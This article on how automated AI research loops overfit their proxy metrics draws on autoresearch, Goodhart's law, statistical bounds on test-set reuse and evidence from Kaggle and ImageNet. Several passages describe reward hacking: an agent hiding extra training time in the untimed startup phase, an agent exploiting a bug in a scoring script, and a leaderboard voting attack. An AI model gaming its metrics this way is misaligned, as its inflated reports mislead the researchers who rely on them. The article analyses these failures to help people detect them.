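# Could overfitting to proxies slow automated AI research?

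## What does it mean for an automated research loop to overfit a proxy?

In an automated research loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes a change to AI software, tests it in an experiment, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. The score is a proxy for a target, which is something the researchers want but cannot easily measure, such as performance on new tasks or at full scale. A loop overfits its proxy when the score improves but the target improves less or not at all.

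The distinction matters because people read the scores of such loops as evidence of how fast AI can improve AI. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its software on a fixed stock of chips, assume that such gains compound, but false gains also compound in the measured total. Suppose a loop's score rises by 5% ten times in a row, or 63% in total. If only half of each gain carries over to the target, the real improvement is 28%. Below, p stands for the fraction of a measured gain that is real.

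Every automated research loop has a proxy it could overfit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same bottleneck in every branch of the literature, the evaluator, which is whatever turns a candidate into a quality signal. In these systems, one candidate is "better" than another only in the sense that the evaluator rates it higher.

### One loop in full: autoresearch

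In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released an automated research loop small enough to describe completely. According to *autoresearch* (2026), three files matter. The first holds the data preparation and evaluation code, which the agent may not change. The second is the training script, which contains the whole model, the optimizer and the training procedure. The agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions that a human writes.

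In each cycle of the loop, the agent edits the training script, for example by changing a learning rate or the design of a layer, then trains a small language model on a single GPU for exactly five minutes. The fixed evaluation code computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of its training. Lower is better. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds the next one on it; otherwise it reverts the file. The cycle runs about 12 times an hour, or 100 times a night.

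Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, an article for Fortune, reported that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when he applied them to a larger model. The *Leaderboard* of Karpathy's nanochat project confirms the 11% figure. It ranks entries by how quickly a machine with eight GPUs can train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The entry for 9 March 2026 credits every change to a private version of autoresearch working on a 12-layer model. The changes also worked on a 24-layer model, reducing the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

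That is a better check than most loops get, because the larger model was twice as deep and the ranking uses a different measure, CORE, which combines 22 evaluations. Karpathy trained the final recipe five times and got an average CORE of 0.2690, against 0.2565 for GPT-2, so the changes helped as a group. The result doesn't show how many of the 20 contributed, since twelve useful changes and eight with no effect could produce the same record. This also was not self-improvement in the strict sense because, as Kahn points out, the agent tuned a much smaller model and did not change its own training.

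All of those experiments scored candidates on a validation set, which a loop can use any number of times. A held-out test set is data that the loop has no access to and that researchers use only to check the final result. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the textbook procedure, in which a researcher selects models on validation data and uses the final test set once. Seven hundred experiments use the same validation set seven hundred times, so the choice of what to keep gradually comes to reflect the quirks of that set as well as real differences between models. Any dataset that a loop uses to make decisions becomes a validation set, even if it is labeled a test set.

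### What the scores stand in for

In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy wrote that an agent swarm can work on any metric that is efficient to evaluate or that "has more efficient proxy metrics such as training a ...". His plan for the large laboratories also relies on proxies, with agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas moving up to larger ones.

Most AI research loops optimize one of three proxies. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right, and it stands in for performance on tasks outside the set. A loss curve tracks a model's prediction error during training. Researchers measure it on small, short runs as a stand-in for the quality of a full-sized model at the end of a long run. A reviewer's judgement is a rating of an idea or a paper, and it stands in for whether the finding is true and worth having. In an automated loop, the reviewer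 is usually another language model.

Each proxy has a different weakness. A benchmark total combines results from very different cases, and *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes "inversions", in which the total ranks two candidates in the opposite order from a case-by-case comparison. Loss values depend on the dataset, so when nanochat switched to new training data in March 2026, its validation losses were no longer comparable with earlier ones, although on fixed data they are less noisy than CORE. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving agents at Cambridge and elsewhere, found that language-model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones.

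### Three kinds of proxy overfitting

*Selection on noise* means choosing a candidate because chance made its score look good. For example, an agent might try twenty rewrites of a classifier's instructions that all leave its accuracy at 80%. The agent tests each version on a fresh batch of 400 questions. Chance typically moves a score on 400 questions by about two points, so the highest of the twenty scores will on average be between 83% and 84%. The agent keeps the version with that score and logs a gain of nearly four points. When it tests that version on another 400 questions, the score falls back to about 80%.

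Noise of this size is common. Before the autoresearch entry, Karpathy trained a model seven times with the same nanochat recipe and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2.

*Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed or reported, without doing the task better. For example, the five-minute clock in autoresearch leaves out startup and compilation. If an agent moved part of the training into the startup phase, the model could train for eight minutes while the clock showed five. The loss would fall without any improvement to the recipe.

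*Transfer failure* is a real gain on the test that does not carry over to other tasks, data or model sizes. Suppose an agent finds that a very high learning rate gives the lowest loss after five minutes of training. The result is repeatable and involves no cheating, but the same learning rate produces a worse model over two weeks of training. Human tuning produces milder cases. According to the nanochat notes, Karpathy had tuned the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates) on 12-layer models, but the best batch size for a 26-layer model turned out to be twice as large.

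Each of these problems needs a different check. A gain that came from noise will disappear when the experiment is rerun with new random seeds and fresh questions. A reward hack will usually survive those reruns because the flaw is in the measurement itself, so somebody has to read the code to find it. A transfer failure can pass both checks and show up only in a trial at the larger scale or on the other tasks. Such a trial takes the most resources, and the proxy was used to avoid running it.

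### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". This observation, now called Goodhart's law, covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four forms according to why a measure M diverges from a goal G.

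In the *regressional* form, M is G plus random error. Picking candidates with a high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error, so their G will predictably fall short of their M. Selection on noise takes this form. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, since no measure is exact. It is also the mildest form, because if all candidates are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best bet among them, though it is not as good as it looks and may not be better than what it replaces.

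The *extremal* form arises when selection reaches a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds, either because people had learned a simplified version of the relation or because a different process governs the new region. Much transfer failure is extremal. Small runs predict large ones tolerably well for the ordinary recipes on which researchers learned the connection, but an agent that searches hard will move beyond those recipes. Some transfer failure is regressional, though. If a change's benefit in a small model is its benefit in a large model plus an effect peculiar to small models, then picking the biggest small-scale gains also favors changes where that extra effect is large. The resulting error is repeatable, so rerunning the experiments will not remove it.

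Reward hacking can fall under either of the other two forms. *Causal* Goodhart covers interventions that break the link between M and G. One variety is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second actor with its own goals. Its best-known variety is the cobra effect, named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. A random search that stumbles on a bug in the scoring script fits the causal description. An agent that has been trained to seek high scores, and that reads the script and exploits the bug, is closer to the cobra effect. The categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat the ordinary cobra effect as metric manipulation by an agent. The distinction matters in practice because a bug found by chance stays fixed once repaired, while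 an agent pursuing the score may find another.

### What false gains do to a loop

How much overfitting slows research depends on what false gains do after the loop accepts them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does damage. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values, with long tails making damage more likely. In a research loop, the effect may also be milder, so that progress continues but requires more work. These effects (wasted effort, a plateau, and harm) call for different evidence, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

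Wasted effort is best measured by how much computing a loop uses for each gain that survives a held-out test. The share of failed experiments doesn't measure this. About 680 of Karpathy's 700 experiments failed, which is normal for a search. *Rehearse* (2026) reports from the logs of AutoSOTA, another system in which agents propose modifications, that the share improving the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward, while the average gain from a successful modification shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. A loop with a perfect metric would show the same pattern as the easy improvements ran out. With an imperfect metric, the loop also needs computing to tell small real gains from luck. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents rerun any modification whose improvement falls within the measured noise, using a second random seed, before accepting it. As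 gains shrink, more of them fall within the noise and need the second run.

At a plateau, the loop stops making progress on the target however long it runs. Iacob and colleagues' search stalled under a fixed evaluation because the strong candidates all looked about the same. One reason, according to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, is that differences between candidates near a strong baseline are often smaller than the noise in the score. Hu and Tang (2026) suggest another possible reason in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the loop keeps a version because of a lucky score, later versions may fail to beat that score even if they are better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their experiments are consistent with it but don't isolate it as the cause.

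But a stalled loop is not enough to show that the proxy is at fault. Gao and colleagues started Karpathy's single-agent loop from a model that their own system had already improved, and it found no changes to accept in 100 experiments. Their team of agents, starting from the same model and using the same metric, found seven further improvements, so the single agent had stalled because of its search, not because the metric could no longer be improved. Showing that a proxy caused a plateau would require changing the metric while keeping the search the same.

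In the worst case, the loop accepts changes that make the target worse while its log shows steady gains. Hu and Tang work out how this can happen. In their experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions, four versions at a time, and the loop keeps the best one if it outscores the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, as measured on 600 held-out questions. If every proposal is slightly and about equally harmful, noise will sometimes make one score higher than the current version, and the loop will accept it. For example, if each proposal lowers true accuracy by one point and the loop accepts one every three rounds, accuracy falls by a third of a point per round on average, while the loop reports a gain every time it accepts. This derivation assumes fresh questions in each round, whereas most loops reuse theirs. A decline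 of this kind appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones, so although the mechanism is sound, it is uncertain how often it occurs.

*Regimes* (2026) describes a run on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory in chat assistants. The improvement over the starting version reached 0.09 after the third accepted change, then fell to 0.01 after the fifth. The loop had a held-out threshold for accepting changes, but it was too loose to stop the last two, which were as likely to hurt as to help. Catching this requires a separate test after every accepted change, because comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a small gain and missed the larger one that was lost.

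The alternative is to remove accepted changes one at a time and see whether the result suffers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, did this with a training recipe that agents had assembled in a speedrun, a contest to train a model in as few steps as possible. Removing components that "were actually hurting" cut the record by about 20 steps. The same round also let the model retune some settings, so the removals may not account for the whole improvement.

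## How far can reusing one test set mislead, in theory?

Suppose a research loop tries 700 candidates, as many as Karpathy's agent did, and scores them all on the same 5,000 yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that every candidate guesses at random, so its true accuracy is 50% and any higher score is a false gain. If the loop keeps the best candidate, its measured accuracy will be about 52%. If it instead combines the candidates according to their scores, its measured accuracy can reach 62%, although it will still get only half of any new questions right.

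### The best of many equal candidates

The typical distance between a candidate's score and its true accuracy is the standard error, √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. For a coin-tosser on 5,000 questions it is √(0.25/5,000), or 0.71 percentage points. Scores spread around the true accuracy in a bell curve, and the chance of a score at least x standard errors too high shrinks roughly in line with e^(−x²/2). Among k candidates, about k × e^(−x²/2) will be that lucky. The luckiest one sits roughly where this number falls to one, which happens at x = √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives a rule of thumb:

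false gain of the best of k ≈ standard error × √(2 ln k)

For 700 candidates, ln k is 6.55 and the square root of twice that is 3.6, so the rule gives a false gain of about 3.6 × 0.71, or 2.6 points. The true average for the best of 700 coin-tossers is 2.2 points. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) includes a short proof that the rule gives an upper limit on the average false gain. The rule overestimates by more when there are few candidates. For the twenty rewritten instructions described earlier, it gives 4.9 points, while the true average is 3.7.

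The logarithm keeps this kind of false gain small. Going from 700 candidates to 7,000 adds less than half a point, and using four times as many questions halves the false gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) uses the rule to judge gains from software that rewrites a model's instructions. In one run on mathematics problems, with three candidates and 100 validation questions, luck could account for about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 6.0 points, and the gain on the held-out test was 4.4 points.

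Real candidates are usually less prone to this than coin-tossers, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If a validation set happens to be easy, all their scores rise together, and the winner stays the same. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that selects and tunes models automatically, measured a false gain of 0.27 points where the rule allowed 1.30. Part of that difference arises because the study compared the winner with a candidate that was already well chosen. But *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) also found that, for a given supply of test questions, scoring every candidate on the same questions inflates the winner's score markedly less than giving each candidate its own.

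### A majority vote among coin-tossers

Picking the winner throws away 699 scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that uses many of them. Their version discards every set of answers that scores below half. A stronger version reverses those answers instead, since a set that is wrong slightly more than half the time becomes useful when every yes turns into a no. On the same 700 coin-tossers, it works like this:

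1. Submit 700 random sets of answers and note the scores. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is 0.8 standard errors, so these scores lie on average 0.56 points above or below 50%.
2. Reverse every set that scored below 50%. A score of 49.4% becomes 50.6%. The 700 sets are now right on 50.56% of the validation questions on average.
3. Answer each question by majority vote. The expected number of correct votes is 700 × 0.5056, or 354, which is four more than half. Chance typically moves that number by √(700 × 0.25), or 13 votes. The correct answer therefore has a lead of 4/13, or 0.3 standard deviations, and on a bell curve that makes the majority right 62% of the time.

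While the false gain is small, it is close to √(k/n) divided by π. Here √(700/5,000) is 0.37, and dividing by 3.14 gives 12 points. The square root grows far faster than the logarithm in the rule for the best single candidate, as these averages for 5,000 questions show:

| Random submissions | Best single score | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 51.7% | 54% | 50% |
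| 700 | 52.2% | 62% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 52.7% | 83% | 50% |

Discarding the low scorers, as Blum and Hardt do, leaves about 350 voters and a score of 58%, which grows at the same rate. In a university lecture, *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) instead keep every vote and weight it by its score minus one half, so votes that score below half get a negative weight. Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.4 points here. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

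The attack doesn't require bad intentions. A statistician does something very similar by picking out the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fitting a model to them on the same data. This can produce a convincing model of a relationship that doesn't exist, an effect known as Freedman's paradox. A research loop that collects many small changes, keeping each because it scored slightly better, also accumulates small gains that are due to luck.

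For yes-or-no questions, no method can beat the √(k/n) rate by more than a constant factor until k approaches n. Questions with more possible answers are harder to exploit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that with m possible answers, the largest false gain is about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, for moderate numbers of submissions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Suresh, 2019) gave efficient attacks that reach this limit. Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, even with a good model to narrow each image down to a few likely categories.

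### Why choosing in response to scores is worse

The 700 random sets of answers were fixed before anyone saw a score. Only the final vote depended on the results, and it raised the false gain from 2 points to 12. Statisticians call a choice *adaptive* when it depends on earlier results from the same data. Ordinary error margins depend on the analyst choosing the model without using the test data, and an adaptive choice violates that condition.

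Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how much data an analyst needs when choosing candidates based on earlier scores. If the analyst fixes all the candidates in advance, the number of examples needed for accurate scores grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the examples lets the analyst square the number of candidates. If each candidate may depend on earlier scores, and those scores are plain averages, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of candidates, so doubling the examples only doubles the number of candidates.

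They found, surprisingly, that adding a suitable amount of random noise to every score fixes much of this. The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates. With a second method it grows little faster than the logarithm of that number, but the method takes too long to run on complex data. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm with n examples can give accurate scores for more than about n² adaptively chosen candidates. For 5,000 examples that is 25 million, far more than any loop described here has tried.

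Noise helps because the voting attack depends on detecting whether each set of answers scored 50.5% or 49.5%. Noise of a few points hides that difference but leaves a real ten-point improvement visible. The formal requirement is *differential privacy*, a standard originally developed to protect personal records. An algorithm meets it if replacing any one example in the dataset barely changes the probability of any output. The analyst can then learn very little about individual examples, but can still learn what is true of the dataset as a whole, which is likely to be true of new data too. In Smith and Ullman's illustration, with 1,000 examples and 100 submissions, the final score was about 10 points too high with exact scores and about 6 points too high with noise added. More noise would have reduced the overfitting further but made the scores less accurate.

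Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this into a procedure for reusing a held-out set in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst works on the training data and uses the held-out set only to check whether a result holds up. If it does, the procedure confirms this without giving a number. If the two sets disagree, it returns a noisy version of the held-out result. A confirmation reveals almost nothing about the held-out set, so the number of checks the procedure can support grows exponentially with the set's size, provided that the analyst does not overfit too often.

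### Counting the possible messages

The same paper proves a simpler guarantee that needs no noise. Start with a single model that somebody chose without looking at the validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its score on n examples is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). Now suppose that the validation set can influence the final model only by selecting one of M possible messages. Before anyone opens the set, it is possible in principle to list all M messages and the model that would follow from each. The chance that *any* model on the list has a score wrong by more than ε is at most M times as large, or 2Me^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the *description-length bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

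gap between score and true accuracy ≤ √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

The bound covers adaptive choices because the list already includes every model the loop could have ended up with. The bound depends on how many different messages the loop could have received, not on how sophisticated the loop is.

With 5,000 examples and δ at 5%, a model chosen without using the validation set (M = 1) has a margin of 1.9 points. If a loop receives 700 exact scores, each with 5,001 possible values, M is 5,001^700 and the margin is 77 points, too wide to be a useful guarantee. If the loop learns only whether each candidate beat the best so far, M falls to 2^700 and the margin to 22 points. If the loop must also stop after 20 improvements, the number Karpathy's agent found, M falls to about 10^38, the number of ways to place up to 20 improvements among 700 candidates. The margin is then 9.6 points. *What Fits (Into Few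 Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* applies this way of counting to loops run by AI agents.

These margins hold even for the worst possible loop, so they are much wider than the errors a typical loop would make. Their difference is more informative than their size. With the same 5,000 examples and 700 trials, cutting the feedback turns a useless guarantee into a usable but loose one.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt built a leaderboard mechanism, the *Ladder*, on this principle. It stores the best score so far and compares each new model's score with that record. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the competitor learns only that the model was not clearly better.

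With a step of one point, a score can improve at most about 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many models people submit. The leaderboard's full history is therefore a short list of improvements and when they occurred, so M is small enough for the description-length bound. A smaller step makes the published scores more precise but allows more improvements, and so more possible histories. With the best step size, the worst-case error shrinks roughly as the cube root of ln(kn)/n. The number of submissions now appears inside a logarithm, as it does for candidates fixed in advance.

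The Ladder also leaves the voting attack few useful submissions to combine. Among random submissions, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on. Adding up these chances for 700 submissions gives about seven records, and the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the other 693 are better or worse than chance. Blum and Hardt tested this on 4,000 random labels. The attack badly inflated the scores on a standard leaderboard, but on the Ladder the error stayed within what chance would produce for a set of random submissions. When they reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions on the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed. For these tests they used a version that sets its own step, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best.

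The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small datasets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that guaranteeing an error below one point takes about a million examples, although no known attack does as much damage as the guarantee allows. The paper also notes that a competitor can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, since each account starts without a record. An automated loop could create the same problem by restarting with an empty history while its agents remember the earlier scores.

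A more serious weakness appears when a benchmark has several scores. A model may be the best so far at coding, at mathematics, or at some weighted mixture of the two, so many more submissions can set some record. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the number of scores needed to lose the Ladder's advantage grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random mixtures of two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. In 95% of trials, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks, mostly with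 32,768 submissions each, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

### What protection costs a research loop

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to loops that improve an AI system. The loop learns only which change, if any, the evaluator accepted. The evaluator counts every possible history of decisions and requires stronger evidence as that number grows. If the evaluation examples are a fair sample that the loop has never seen, then with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, every accepted change is a real improvement on tasks of that kind. In trials where a small language model tuned a classifier, none of the accepted changes were false improvements, compared with as many as 20.7% under other methods. The final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

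With this guarantee, however, small improvements become impossible to confirm. Suppose a loop tests eight changes per round on 5,000 questions, and each change alters the outcome on a tenth of them. According to Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement the evaluator can reliably detect is 1.7 points in the first round and 5.6 points by round 200, after ten accepted changes. Real gains usually shrink over a run, as they did in AutoSOTA, so a loop with this guarantee will eventually reject most of the real improvements it finds unless somebody supplies more questions. Detecting a 1.7-point improvement at round 200 would take about eleven times as many questions. A loop without the guarantee can keep going, but nobody will be able to tell from its log which gains are real and which are luck.

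### From the worst case to actual research

In theory, reusing a test set can mislead by a few points if the loop only selects the best-scoring models, and by tens of points if it exploits exact scores on a small set of yes-or-no questions. The mathematics can't show how close real researchers or agents come to the second case. Blum and Hardt suggest they may stay far from it, because an analyst who only uses the test set to check whether a new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. Feldman and colleagues add that attacking a benchmark with many categories takes enough sophistication that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do it by accident. Both arguments depend on researchers' habits, which may not be shared by an agent that reads every score to the last decimal place and keeps any improvement, however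 small. Heavily reused benchmarks have held up better than the worst case would suggest, but that is evidence about the human researchers who used them.

None of these bounds covers transfer failure, because they all compare a model's score on n examples with the score the same model would get on unlimited similar examples. A larger validation set would therefore not reveal that a change improves a 12-layer model but harms a 24-layer one. The bounds don't cover reward hacking either, since a hack usually works on fresh examples too.

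## Have human researchers and AutoML overfitted their benchmarks?

Human researchers have overfitted their benchmarks far less than the worst case allows. On fresh tests, scores often fell, but the best systems mostly remained the best. Automatic tuning on small datasets has overfitted more. Language models can also memorize the test questions, which is a separate problem.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

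By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and many had tuned their models directly on those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set for each benchmark, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the work of the original student labelers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and hired online workers to check them, using instructions based on the original ones.

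Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed, and the later models lost the least. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old images, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had more chances to adapt to those images.

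Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Taken literally, that puts p, the real share of a gain, above 1. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 98% has little room left to improve. Comparing an early neural network with the best model of 2018 on each benchmark gives a more cautious picture:

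| Benchmark | Gain on old images | Gain on new images | Errors removed, old images | Errors removed, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9 points | 18.0 points | 86% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 26.4 points | 28.2 points | 61% | 50% |

Measured by errors removed, the gains carried over a little less than fully. By either measure, most of the progress was real.

### Why a lower score need not mean overfitting

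Recht and colleagues split the drop in a model's score from the old test set to the new one into three parts. The *adaptivity gap* is the difference between the model's score on the old test set and its true accuracy on images of that kind. Reusing the test set can cause only this part. The *distribution gap* is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the old kind of image and on the new kind. The rest is chance, which rarely moves a score by more than one point on a test set of 10,000 images.

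The distribution gap can be large even when the new images look equivalent. Recht and colleagues recorded how often workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, then built three ImageNet test sets of correctly labeled photographs from the same pool. On the set that most closely matched the original pick rate, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked photographs. The choice of correctly labeled photographs therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, enough to account for the whole 11.8-point drop.

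This does not prove that the adaptivity gap was zero, because reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing the rankings. Ruling that out would require a second test set from the same original batch of data, which neither benchmark had.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle usually divides each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers for both parts without knowing which questions belong to which, and they see only their public score until the contest ends. The private score decides the winner. With a random split, neither part is systematically harder, so a persistent gap between the two scores points to overfitting.

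*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average gap was within two points and as likely to favor the private score as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and the other four had very little data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

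Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions. Two competitions showed no visible gap, while public scores were about a point too high in one and about a point too low in the other. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

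The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. That is almost the same ratio as 700 candidates to 5,000 questions, at which a majority vote among random guessers gains 12 false points on yes-or-no questions. The competition showed no such gain. One likely reason is that nobody had all the scores, because the public leaderboard shows only each competitor's best result (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025).

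*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking behaved more like an automated loop, adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results showed a sharp peak on the public data that was absent from the private data, and it finished eighth.

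### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the most direct and most recent measurement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five small image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set. Both came from the same pool of models, so the difference measures how much a researcher's reported score rises from breaking the rule against tuning on test data.

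On CIFAR-10, the gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the model design. It was zero in almost half of the runs, nearly always because tuning on either set led to the same settings. On MRPC, a benchmark of about 4,000 sentence pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. On each benchmark, tuning on the test set swapped at most one pair of neighbors in the ranking of eight model designs. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the CIFAR-10 winners on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage disappeared, as expected if the gain was false.

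They conclude that researchers can tune on test data fairly safely if they say so and everyone does the same. That is less reassuring for a research loop. An error of 0.1 points does little harm when the designs being compared are half a point apart, but a loop in its later stages may be accepting changes worth 0.1 points each. Random search is also a mild test, because it ignores earlier scores when choosing what to try next. And the experiment covered only single searches, so it can't show how much overfitting builds up when many groups use the same test set for years.

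### Language models that have seen the questions

A language model can score too high on a benchmark because its training data, which comes largely from the internet, may include the questions and answers. This problem has little to do with repeated testing. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model.

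Zhang and colleagues took more care than most to show that their new test was no harder than GSM8K. They showed annotators five problems at a time, one of them new, and the annotators identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models that could not have been trained on GSM8K, because they predate it, did about equally well on both tests.

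Some other models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. The losses affected whole model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized the benchmark. The correlation was moderate, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation. Even the models with large losses could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

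The scores of the strongest models of 2024 barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the developers of these models had filtered the training data better. But Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

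That protection may not extend to harder tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. But the paper also reports that some models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

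Memorizing answers is closer to reward hacking than to selection on noise, even if nobody intended it, because rerunning the test gives the same inflated result.

### AutoML and overtuning

*AutoML* (automated machine learning) software searches for a model's settings or architecture by training many candidates and comparing their validation scores. It is the closest forerunner of today's research loops because it selects candidates by score alone.

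Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that a hyperparameter search can overfit the validation score, much as a model can overfit its training data. In their experiments on artificial data, as Schneider, Bischl and Feurer recount in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), validation results kept improving while test results got worse. This happened because the search selected settings that scored well by chance. Their evidence from real data was more limited.

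Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens. During a search, the current best setting is replaced whenever another gets a better validation score. The paper defines *overtuning* as the test error of the current best setting minus the lowest test error of any setting that has held that position. Suppose the default setting has a test error of 20%. The search finds a setting with a test error of 15%, then replaces it with one that has a better validation score but a test error of 16%. The overtuning is one percentage point. Dividing that by the search's largest improvement over the default, five points, gives a *relative overtuning* of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the improvement was lost. If the relative overtuning is above 1, the final setting is worse than the default.

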